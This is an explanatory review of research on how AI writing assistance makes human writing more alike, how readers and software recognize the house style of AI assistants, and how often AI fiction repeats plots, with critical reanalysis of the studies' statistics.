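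The result links homogenization to alignment, since the base model had no significant effect even though people used it just as much. But the experiment can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning.

### Better-rated stories that are more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had access to AI.

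Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 percent higher for novelty than those by people who wrote alone, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its audience and how publishable it would be as a book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Readers also found the five-idea stories slightly less boring. Most of the improvement came from writers who had scored low on a creativity test. Access to five ideas brought their stories' ratings up to those of the more creative writers, an example of rating convergence.

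Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of all the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories by people who wrote alone averaged 89.96. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser report these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the 8.10-point range of scores among the unaided stories. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, mistakenly describe the percentages as rises in the similarity score itself, which rose by only about 1 percent.

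It would be hard for a reader to notice such a small change. Readers compare stories with each other rather than with a mathematical average, but in a large group the two measures are roughly related:

similarity to the average ≈ √(average similarity between pairs)

The unaided stories' score of 0.8996 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.81 between pairs of stories, and the one-idea group's score of 0.9083 corresponds to about 0.825. Two stories from the one-idea group would therefore be about 1.6 points closer than two unaided stories. In Zhang and colleagues' study of verbalized sampling, a change of 7.4 points in the embedding distance between stories barely affected readers' scores. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because different embedding models spread their scores differently, but the 7.4-point change is much larger.

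The increase looks bigger when compared with the normal variation between stories. The published standard errors imply that the unaided stories' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, then about 65 percent of the time, a story from the one-idea group would be closer to its group's average than an unaided story would be to its own. If AI had no effect, this would happen 50 percent of the time. Researchers with hundreds of scores can easily detect such a difference, but a reader who saw six stories, about four of them from writers with access to AI, had almost no chance of noticing it.

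Other experiments have also found a loss of diversity. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that collaboration with AI reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Excluding one outlier lowered the estimate to 0.66. The estimate is imprecise because so few studies measured diversity. It is also relative to the usual spread of scores, so a large effect could still be a small difference to someone reading the texts.

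### Story ideas from ten invented characters

Wan and Kalman argue that the stories became more alike because Doshi and Hauser used an identical prompt to generate ideas for everyone who wanted help with the same topic. When Wan and Kalman ran one of these prompts 30 times, asking for a story about an adventure on another planet, they could see that the ideas were highly similar before they measured anything. This sameness was obvious to people who read the ideas as a set, but faint in the stories that writers had based on such ideas.

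For their own experiment, Wan and Kalman used a model to invent ten personas, including Carlos, who is from the Caribbean and loves comedy and technology. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots in the style of each. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 87.4 for plots by the same persona and 91.0 for ideas from the original prompt. The final analysis covered stories by 97 new participants, of whom 32 wrote alone, 33 could request one plot and 32 could request up to five.

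This time, access to AI ideas didn't raise similarity. Compared with unaided stories, similarity scores were 0.49 points lower for stories written with one AI plot and 0.36 points lower for those written with up to five, but neither difference was significant. In a separate analysis of pairs, the one-plot stories were significantly less alike than the unaided ones (p = 0.019). But a more cautious test, which gave each story a single score, found no significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.103).

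The experiment was small and had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. Even so, an increase as large as the original 0.87 points is unlikely for these ideas, because it lies outside the 95 percent confidence interval for the one-plot group. The published p-value implies that this interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.5 points. AI help therefore doesn't necessarily make people's stories more alike.

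None of Wan and Kalman's participants received ideas from the original prompt, so their experiment doesn't refute what Doshi and Hauser found. Everyday use may also be closer to Doshi and Hauser's experiment, since ten people who ask the same assistant for a space adventure won't get ideas from ten different personas unless they or the developer arrange it. Wan and Kalman used software to compare the stories, so we don't know whether readers would have found the new collection more varied.

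### Why narrower ratings don't mean that readers noticed

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, ran a much larger experiment on how readers perceive AI-assisted writing. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100, one of which was that COVID-19 vaccination should be compulsory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or paragraph. The participant edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

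A separate group of 10,017 readers rated 10,008 paragraphs on 29 attributes, including clarity, the writer's confidence and the writer's likely income. They didn't know who had written the paragraphs, and the researchers didn't mention AI. Readers found paragraphs written with AI help much more informative (up 23.4 points out of 100) and their writers more confident (up 7.8) and less angry (down 3.7). The three AI models changed readers' impressions in largely the same ways.

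The ratings also became less spread out on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. The spread narrowed partly because AI help raised ratings most for people whose own writing made the weakest impression. Writers at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained only 2.6, which would shrink the gap between two such writers by about 16 points. The scale's upper limit may also play a part, because a paragraph that already scores 90 can't gain another 18 points.

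This is another case of rating convergence, though Röttger and colleagues describe it as a homogenization of perceptions. The ratings could converge even if one of the two writers argued for compulsory vaccination and the other against a tax, with no argument or phrase in common. Each reader rated only ten paragraphs, and if propositions were assigned at random, about 63 percent of readers never saw two paragraphs on the same proposition. The convergence becomes visible only when researchers combine the scores of thousands of people.

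No one in the experiment read many AI-assisted texts on the same topic. A newspaper editor who read fifty AI-assisted letters about the same tax might notice that the writers all sounded equally sure of themselves.

The same caution applies to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), in which a model rewrote 1,375 existing student essays and GPT-5 was used to measure six features of their structure. Variance in cohesion, or how well an essay holds together, fell by 70 to 78 percent, while the essays became more varied in the number of perspectives they covered. The students took no part in the rewriting. The drop in cohesion variance may also mean only that the disorganized essays became easier to follow.

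### Effects on trust and persuasion

Readers can respond differently to AI-assisted writing without noticing that it is uniform. To test trust, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the writer. The researchers told readers that the writer would receive three times whatever they passed on and could return some of it. To test persuasion, they asked 7,996 other readers to rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it.

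The table shows the advantage of AI-assisted paragraphs over human ones. "Distortion" is how much AI help changed readers' ratings of the same writer in the main study.

| Outcome | All paragraphs | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money passed to the writer, out of 20 pence | +1.56 | +0.58 | +2.49 |
| Shift toward the paragraph's position, out of 100 points | +1.41 | No significant difference | +2.87 |

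Readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found their paragraphs more persuasive, especially where AI had most changed the impression the writing gave. Röttger and colleagues conclude that this distortion, rather than AI help as such, caused the effects. However, they couldn't assign distortion at random. AI help changed weak writing the most, so the high-distortion group probably contained the least convincing human paragraphs, which almost any competent rewrite would have improved.

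Readers saw these paragraphs one at a time, among texts by other people, so the results don't show how much readers would trust the same confident tone after seeing it in hundreds of letters and emails.

### The direction of convergence

A rise in average similarity doesn't show which writers changed. If two groups of writers are 10 points apart in style, they will end up 4 points apart whether each group moves 3 points toward the other or one moves 6 points and the other stays where it is. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, cite a text-completion experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) that found a one-sided change. The title of the 2025 paper states that AI suggestions "homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances".

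Whether people notice a change like this should depend on which writing they know. Someone familiar with the disappearing style can compare the new texts with it, while a reader who knows only Western writing may find them normal.

The study by Röttger and colleagues gives some evidence of how such a change affects readers, although all its writers lived in the UK. With AI help, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. The odds that they thought the writer was White rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1. Readers' impressions of the writer changed, but they couldn't tell because they didn't know who had written which paragraph.

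Ideas can also converge before anyone starts writing. Inoshita and colleagues summarize an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike. The explanation was that ChatGPT had suggested similar ideas to different people. Someone with a longer list may believe the tool has broadened their thinking, and they would see the overlap only by comparing lists with another user.

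### More users and more assistants

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as more people adopt the same assistant. Participants wrote short stories or proposed explanations for puzzles, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested that a cloud was blocking the view, that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing the stars. Three answers by Qwen3, the study's model, all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter, a repetition that anyone reading them together would notice.

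People recruited online rated each text for usability and creativity. As AI adoption increased, the average rating generally rose and diversity, measured with embeddings, generally fell. Both changed most when users copied the model's answer. Diversity fell less when the person wrote a draft for the AI to finish or finished the AI's draft, but at full adoption it was still lower than among people working alone.

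Nguyen and colleagues calculate the diversity of a mixed population from three average distances: between two unaided texts (H), between two assisted texts (A), and between an unaided text and an assisted one (B). If x is the share of people who use the assistant:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

If H is 0.8, A is 0.4 and B is 0.75 (invented values), diversity is 0.8 when nobody uses the assistant, 0.787 when 10 percent of people do, 0.675 at 50 percent and 0.4 when everyone does. Early adoption reduces diversity only slightly because nearly every pair of texts still includes an unaided one. Average quality, by contrast, changes in direct proportion to adoption. With values like these, the first users improve their own work, while even someone who read every text would see little loss of variety. The first few assisted texts can even add variety if they differ enough from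 the unaided ones.

Working with more than one assistant may preserve some of the diversity. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analyzed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. The two assistants had different roles. On an argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence. They gave short comments on the writer's text instead of writing the essay.

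The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, but the difference between one and two assistants narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). The experiment had no group with two general-purpose assistants, so the assistants' separate roles may matter more than their number. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, which they could notice themselves, unlike a 0.011 difference in similarity.

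### What writers know about the resemblance

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers also rated the novelty and usefulness of their own stories. These ratings didn't differ significantly between writers with and without access to AI, so the writers didn't see the improvement that readers saw. The ratings can't show whether the writers noticed that AI made their stories more similar.

In the study by Kumar and colleagues, people with AI help more often said the support had prompted ideas they wouldn't have had alone. They may have been right even if other people received the same ideas. One ChatGPT user complained that its examples lacked variety, but that user was judging a single session.

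Writers often accept AI text with little change. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, participants edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in just over half of those, they said it expressed their opinion better than what they had written.

The team then tested warnings by showing some of 669 new writers a message saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers had said they disliked the idea of this happening to them, but the warnings had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Writers who saw no warning preferred it 57.8 percent of the time. The messages were about distortion, so the result doesn't show how writers would react to learning that other people's paragraphs sounded much like theirs.

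Another experiment helps explain why writers accept the distortion. The researchers had the model write several versions and used software to choose the one least likely to exaggerate the writer's position. This reduced the exaggeration by about 55 percent, but writers preferred the AI paragraph less often, in 48.8 percent of cases instead of 58.9 percent. The selected paragraphs gave writers less of the boost in clarity and confidence they had wanted.

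A reward for originality gives writers a reason to depart from the model's suggestions. Jo and Raghavan asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a sales pitch for a digital camera, half of them with access to an OpenAI model. Participants could earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality, with originality judged in an imagined competition with thousands of entries. Among people with AI access, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding metrics. For stories, the effect was mostly in the same direction but not significant. Even with the originality bonus, people who used AI produced less varied texts than people who wrote alone.

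Most participants with AI access asked for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were much more alike than the final texts. Many of the story drafts began with "I woke up". After editing, the stories no longer shared noticeably more wording than unaided stories, but they were still more alike on most embedding metrics. A reader looking for repeated phrases would probably notice nothing unusual in the final stories, but might still find their plots or narrative style familiar.

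Participants often disliked the drafts. One said that the AI made the text feel "too computer generated", and others tried to make it sound more like themselves. People with the originality bonus also kept less of the AI's wording. Jo and Raghavan suggest that writers may generally be aware that AI produces a homogeneous style. That's possible, but a writer can find a draft bland without knowing that other people received a similar one. The competition instructions also told participants to stand out, which alone gave them a reason to change the AI's text.

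Twenty-three of the story writers had a better chance to notice the repetition because they asked for three or more complete drafts. But the comments that Jo and Raghavan quote are about quality and personal voice, not similarity between drafts. Experience with AI didn't make participants more wary either. Those who were more familiar with these tools tended to keep more of the suggested text, which made their writing more alike.

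## Recognizing the house style of AI assistants

One of the writers in Jo and Raghavan's experiment complained that a draft felt "computer generated", which implies that the writer had some idea of how AI text usually sounds. Many people believe they can recognize this house style, meaning the wording, rhythm and structure that AI assistants' outputs share. Researchers test this belief by showing people texts and asking whether a person or a model wrote them.

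When a reader correctly judges whether an AI or a person wrote an unfamiliar article, that is indirect evidence of sameness among AI texts. The reader must have spotted something that AI texts tend to have and human texts tend to lack. If AI texts had nothing in common, experience with earlier ones would not help readers recognize the next.

Readers who recognize AI text have not necessarily noticed that AI texts are alike, since an invented fact or a flat tone can give a text away even if it has little else in common with other AI texts. They also may not find a recognizable style monotonous. People can identify a favorite columnist within a paragraph and still look forward to the next column. And a failure to recognize AI text doesn't show that the texts are varied, since every copy of a repeated story might pass for human work. The reasons readers give for their guesses therefore matter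 as well as their accuracy.

### Five people who are seldom fooled

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles in English. Half came from eight American publications, including *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*. For each published article, a model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The freelancers read the articles in random order, without titles, and didn't know that they came in pairs. They explained every decision in a paragraph and weren't told which answers were right.

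GPT-4o wrote 30 of the first 60 articles. Four annotators who didn't use language models for writing identified 56.7 percent of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human articles as AI, so they were close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5. Five annotators who often used models for writing and editing identified 92.7 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled only about 3 percent of the human ones.

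Experience doesn't fully explain this gap, because Russell and colleagues also selected these five for their accuracy. One came from the original group of annotators. To find the other four, they recruited ten more people who edited AI text and had a background in writing or editing, and tested them on five difficult articles. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then got at least 90 percent of the full set right. Six of the eleven experienced people therefore didn't make the panel.

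The experts had to be highly accurate on the first 60 articles to join, so the later sets are a fairer test. The table averages the five experts' individual results.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles identified | Human articles wrongly flagged | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 of 60 |
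| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid AI habits | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 of 60 |

One annotator accounts for most of the drop on o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new at the time. This annotator treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and identified 16.7 percent of the o1-pro articles and then none of those in the last set. Another annotator, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often, identified only 80 percent of Claude's articles and mistook 30 percent of the human ones in that set for AI writing. But three others who had never used Claude identified at least 96.7 percent of its articles, so much of what they had learned from one company's model evidently applied to another's.

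For the last set of articles, the researchers compiled the experts' own clues into a guide and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The experts' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. One remaining clue was that the humanized articles used the titles "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

It is less clear how well people recognize AI fiction. In a pilot with stories from r/WritingPrompts, the four inexperienced annotators identified 62.5 percent of the AI stories and the one experienced annotator 96.7 percent. The published results list false-alarm rates of 77 to 93 percent, which would mean that everyone mistook most of the human stories for AI. But those figures may really be the share of human stories identified correctly, since Russell and colleagues say that the inexperienced annotators did better on stories than on articles. Even so, the Reddit stories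 contained easy clues, such as "u" for "you" and words in capital letters.

### What gave the articles away

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' 1,500 explanations into categories they had developed by hand. The percentages below are the share of explanations that mention each cue, and one explanation could mention several. The explanations cover both human and AI articles, and both right and wrong answers.

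| Cue | Share | What experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also"; lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Hardly any errors |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds formal, like the article itself |
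| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15.0% | Very regular headings, lists and paragraph lengths |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | Optimistic summaries |
| Formality | 12.3% | Few contractions, filler words or slang |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | The same invented experts in unrelated articles |
| Tone | 9.3% | Always neutral or positive |
| Introductions | 7.3% | Generic openings or scene-setting |
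| Factual accuracy | 7.2% | Invented or inconsistent facts |
| Topics | 3.1% | Little about violence or other dark subjects |

Most of the common cues are habits that recur across texts, which supports the idea that the experts had learned a shared style. Factual errors appear in only 7.2 percent of explanations, so they can't account for much of the experts' success. Originality is harder to interpret, because an article can be dull without resembling any other.

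A few comments show that annotators were comparing articles from memory. One described a sentence pattern that they had been noticing with AI and had probably mentioned before. Another joked when Dr. Emily Carter appeared again that she "by now has more than a lifetime's worth of qualifications".

Yet even experts can miss obvious repetition. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude's, but only one of the five experts noticed such names. Each expert had favorite cues. One concentrated on an article's flow, for instance, and another on whether the quotations sounded natural. This helps explain why the group was more reliable than any one member.

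Paraphrasing made the vocabulary more noticeable. Explanations mentioned typical AI words for 88 percent of the paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8 percent of the ordinary GPT-4o articles. GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so it could add more of these words on the second pass.

The inexperienced annotators looked at vocabulary too, but they suspected any fancy or uncommon word. They also attributed neutral articles to AI and expected people to write more grammatically than models. Experts knew which words to look for, though this sometimes misled them. When they mistook a human article for AI, 31 percent of their explanations cited vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial".

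### Readers who do no better than chance

Most people in such experiments do much worse than the expert panel. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier results, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions, such as those in online profiles. They recognized the AI-written ones 50 to 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In an older study of GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent.

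In a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery (2024), readers correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or an AI 46.6 percent of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since replaced the one that wrote the poems.

Readers who score below 50 percent may still see a difference between AI and human poems. People who can't tell the two apart will be right about half the time, while people who sort them perfectly but attach the wrong labels will always be wrong. A score of 46.6 percent is too close to 50 to suggest that many readers did this. But if some assumed that the more pleasing poems were human, and the AI poems were more pleasing, their accuracy would fall below chance.

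*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found the same difficulty with news. It compared human news texts with texts from six models, including GPT-4o and open models with as few as 7 billion parameters. Participants gave human and AI texts almost identical scores when judging whether a human or an AI had written them, and couldn't reliably identify the work of any of the six models. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, which suggests that people learned from reading many in a row. After about 30 texts it declined, and participants increasingly called everything fake, probably because they were tired.

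Accusations from ordinary readers are hard to interpret. When Amazon customers complain in reviews that a book is AI-generated, some may have recognized the style and others may be wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* does not establish how common each case is.

### Learning from feedback

If AI texts share a style, people should be able to learn it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this with 254 native Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They gave a May 2024 version of GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and told it to continue in the same style. Participants then saw about 100 words of the model's continuation beside about 100 words from the rest of the original, and had to choose the human passage. Each person judged 17 pairs from many genres. About half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right.

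People with feedback chose correctly 65.1 percent of the time and people without it 55.4 percent. In a statistical model of the feedback group, each further pair multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.054:

odds after n more pairs = starting odds × 1.054ⁿ

Someone who starts with a 55 percent chance has odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. After ten more pairs the odds are about 2.07, which is a 67 percent chance. The actual improvement was more erratic than this smooth curve. People who got no feedback did not improve significantly.

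Every pair was new, so feedback on one could help with the next only if the AI passages had something in common. But part of what participants learned was to stop assuming that the easier passage was human, as they tended to do. They found the AI passage easier to read in about 70 percent of pairs. Milička and colleagues found that without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed easier to read. With feedback, they were only 3.4 times as high, so these participants had partly corrected the mistake.

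Some participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they could see a difference between the passages but had the labels reversed. Participants without feedback also made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and their accuracy was then below 50 percent.

How often participants used AI had no significant relation to their accuracy. This seems to contradict the results from the expert panel, but the two studies examined different aspects of AI use. Russell and colleagues looked for people who wrote and edited with AI and kept only the most accurate, while Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models. An earlier review in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It suggests that frequent interaction with models may help people recognize habits such as constant positivity, but that seeing a mix of human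 and AI content online does not, and may even make AI text seem more human.

The Czech passages also gave readers fewer clues. They came from the middle of a text and had no formatting, so readers couldn't look for a generic introduction, a tidy conclusion or regular headings. The model was imitating a human text, which probably suppressed some of its usual style.

### When both texts had AI help

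Tabach (2026) gave readers a harder task in *Can Humans Detect AI?* Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces for and against remote work with help from a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Some were warned that an AI detection tool would analyze their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of these pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had used AI.

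Judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13 percent of the time. The two groups' pieces didn't differ measurably in vocabulary, sentence structure or use of pronouns, and both consisted almost entirely of text copied from the chatbot. Tabach concludes that the judges responded to something these measurements don't capture.

That may be true, but the published p-value of 0.0002 overstates the evidence because it treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they involved only 41 pieces of writing. Each piece appeared in nearly 100 comparisons on average, so one or two unusually natural pieces could have produced the whole difference. Every piece was also written with access to AI, so the experiment can't show whether judges could recognize AI text.

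Most of the other texts that people judged in these studies came from models released in 2024 or earlier, and readers may find current models easier or harder to recognize. Software has become better at the task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested 72 language models from the past two years as detectors on 36,427 documents. The strongest were about as accurate as specialized detectors at identifying who wrote the prose, and they could quote the passages that revealed the author. Their explanations agreed with earlier analyses of AI writing. A single text evidently contains enough clues to identify its source, though people may not notice the ones that software uses.

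### Varied vocabulary and uniform essays

Some familiar measures of variety would not detect this style. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compares 240 essays by people with 120 by four versions of ChatGPT, all on whether broad knowledge is better than specialization. One of its measures, the moving-average type-token ratio, is the average share of different words in every run of 50 consecutive words in an essay. Forms of the same word, such as "learn" and "learned", count as one.

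The ChatGPT essays averaged 42.99 different words per 50 and the human essays 38.49, so the AI essays were more varied by this measure. But the scores varied much less within each version of ChatGPT than within each group of human writers. The standard deviation was 0.57 to 0.81 for the four versions and 1.57 to 2.09 for the eight human groups, which differed in education and first language. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of GPT-3.5 essays would score between 40.2 and 42.4, and the same share of essays by native speakers with a high school education would score between 34.3 and 42.5.

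The same was true of how often a word recurred within 20 words of its last use. Models repeated words that closely less often than people did, and were more consistent. But essays by o4-mini varied more in length than those of any human group.

Length explains part of the narrow range in vocabulary scores, because an average over a longer essay is more stable. GPT-3.5's essays were about 1.7 times as long as the human ones. If random variation shrinks with the square root of length, a human standard deviation of 2.08 would fall to about 1.6 in essays that long, still far above 0.57. A stronger objection is that each human group contained 30 different people, while each version of ChatGPT answered the same question 30 times. One person who wrote 30 essays on specialization might be just as consistent. ChatGPT's consistency still matters to readers, because so many people now use it to write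 their essays.

The vocabulary score measures variety within a single essay, so it can't show whether many essays use the same words. "Testament" counts as another distinct word however many other essays use it. Kendro and colleagues instead trained software to recognize the typical pattern of scores. Using four measures that don't depend on length, it correctly classified 97.2 percent of the essays in a test set as human or AI. They didn't ask readers to judge the essays, so we don't know whether anyone would have noticed the difference.

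### Repeated sentence patterns

Experts mentioned sentence structure in more than a third of their explanations, and metrics that count words don't capture it well. Shaib and colleagues proposed a more suitable approach in a 2024 paper on what they call syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur across a set of texts. These two invented sentences show how it works:

> This quiet harbor became the heart of coastal trade.
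>
> That old library remains a symbol for young readers.

Two sentences can have no words in common but share the same sequence of parts of speech: determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, noun, preposition, adjective, noun. A researcher can count how many texts contain this sequence. If it appears in 40 of 100 AI articles and in 5 of 100 human articles on the same subjects, it is part of the models' style.

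The human comparison is necessary because some sequences, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, appear in almost any English text. The compression method that Shaib and colleagues tested on news summaries also uses parts of speech, but it gives only an overall score. Templates show which patterns repeat, so a reader can judge whether they are annoying.

This method should detect the experts' lists of three, which often have the form "noun, noun and noun". It can't detect overused words, because it discards the words and keeps only their parts of speech. It also can't detect a habit of ending on an optimistic note, because a model can express optimism in many different sentences. A metric that covered most of the experts' cues would have to combine templates with a count of overused words and an analysis of how articles begin and end.

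### Training a model out of its usual style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* provides evidence that the house style is a default that further training can change, rather than an unavoidable result of how language models work. In the first part of the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 20 sample passages by a well-known author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. Writers from leading creative writing programs received the same instructions. The commercial detector Pangram still recognized 97 percent of the AI excerpts as AI-written.

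The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages they based the test on out of the training data. Pangram recognized only 3 percent of the new excerpts, and readers' preferences changed too.

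The paper reports those preferences as odds ratios, which can make them look more extreme than they are. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio compares the AI's odds with the human writer's:

odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

Trained readers chose the fine-tuned models' excerpts as better capturing an author's style 74 percent of the time (an odds ratio of 8.16). The table converts the other results to percentages in the same way.

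| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained readers, match with the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, match with the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, trained readers were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently Pangram classified it as AI. General readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density explained only 16.4 percent of this effect among trained readers before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterward.

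These results suggest that the model can write outside its usual style. GPT-4o had already gone through preference tuning, but fine-tuning it on one author's books replaced its default voice, which detailed instructions and 20 examples had failed to do. The style therefore probably comes from the later stages of training. The experiment can't show which stage is responsible, because it didn't include a base model or a copy with only supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is also uneven, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30.

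Software did the detecting, and the experiment asked its readers only which excerpt they preferred. The paper cites a report in *The New Yorker* that even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

A model can also lose the familiar style without its outputs becoming more varied. A detector that has learned how AI assistants normally write may fail to recognize a model with a new voice, even if that model uses the same voice and the same few plots every time. Each fine-tuned model in this experiment contributed a single excerpt, but someone who requested a dozen stories from one of them might soon learn to recognize its habits.

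## Repeated plots, names and tropes in AI fiction

Models also repeat plots. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with "Give It Up", a very short story by Franz Kafka. The narrator, hurrying to the station in a town he doesn't know well, asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The team gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and collected 100 continuations.

None of the continuations resembled Kafka's. In 50, the policeman tells the narrator to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. In others he walks with the narrator to show the way. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16. Each is a sensible way to continue the story, and someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the bakery recurs.

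Kafka's ending is a hard standard because hardly anyone else would have thought of it. If 100 people had continued the story, many would probably have had the policeman give directions too. It's much less likely that half would have had him say to take the second left, but nobody ran that comparison.

### Scoring how often a plot point recurs

Xu and colleagues wanted to count such repetitions even when the wording differs, so they devised the Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind"). They first split a story into short segments of 30 or 50 words. To score segment i, they cut the story off after segment 1, then after segment 2, and so on up to the segment just before i. At each cut, a model writes 20 new continuations. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains a plot development like the one in segment i, ignoring details such as names and dates. The share that do is the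 echo rate, p. The score combines the echo rates from all the cuts:

score of segment i = −Σ λʲ × ln(pⱼ) ÷ Σ λʲ, for cuts j = 1 to i − 1

The constant λ is 0.9, so later cuts count for less. A model that generates the same development after reading one segment has a stronger tendency toward it than a model that does so after reading everything leading up to it. A low score means the plot point recurs often.

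Suppose the fourth segment of a story about a car from the future reveals an unconscious driver. If the driver turns up in 10, 50 and 80 percent of the continuations from the three cuts, the score is 1.15. If he never turns up in the continuations from the first cut, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The highest published scores are 13.82, the value for an echo rate of one in a million, so the software apparently substitutes that rate for zero. The score then jumps from 1.15 to 5.39. Yet a plot point with a true rate of 10 percent would be missing from 20 continuations about 12 percent of the time, so the score for a single segment can depend a lot on luck.

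Averages over many segments are more reliable. The team scored 50 Reddit stories and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same starting points. The human stories scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations, so much of what Llama 3 repeated was also common in GPT-4's output.

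The human stories were also scored against continuations written by models, so their high scores show that models seldom produce these plots, but not necessarily that other people seldom do.

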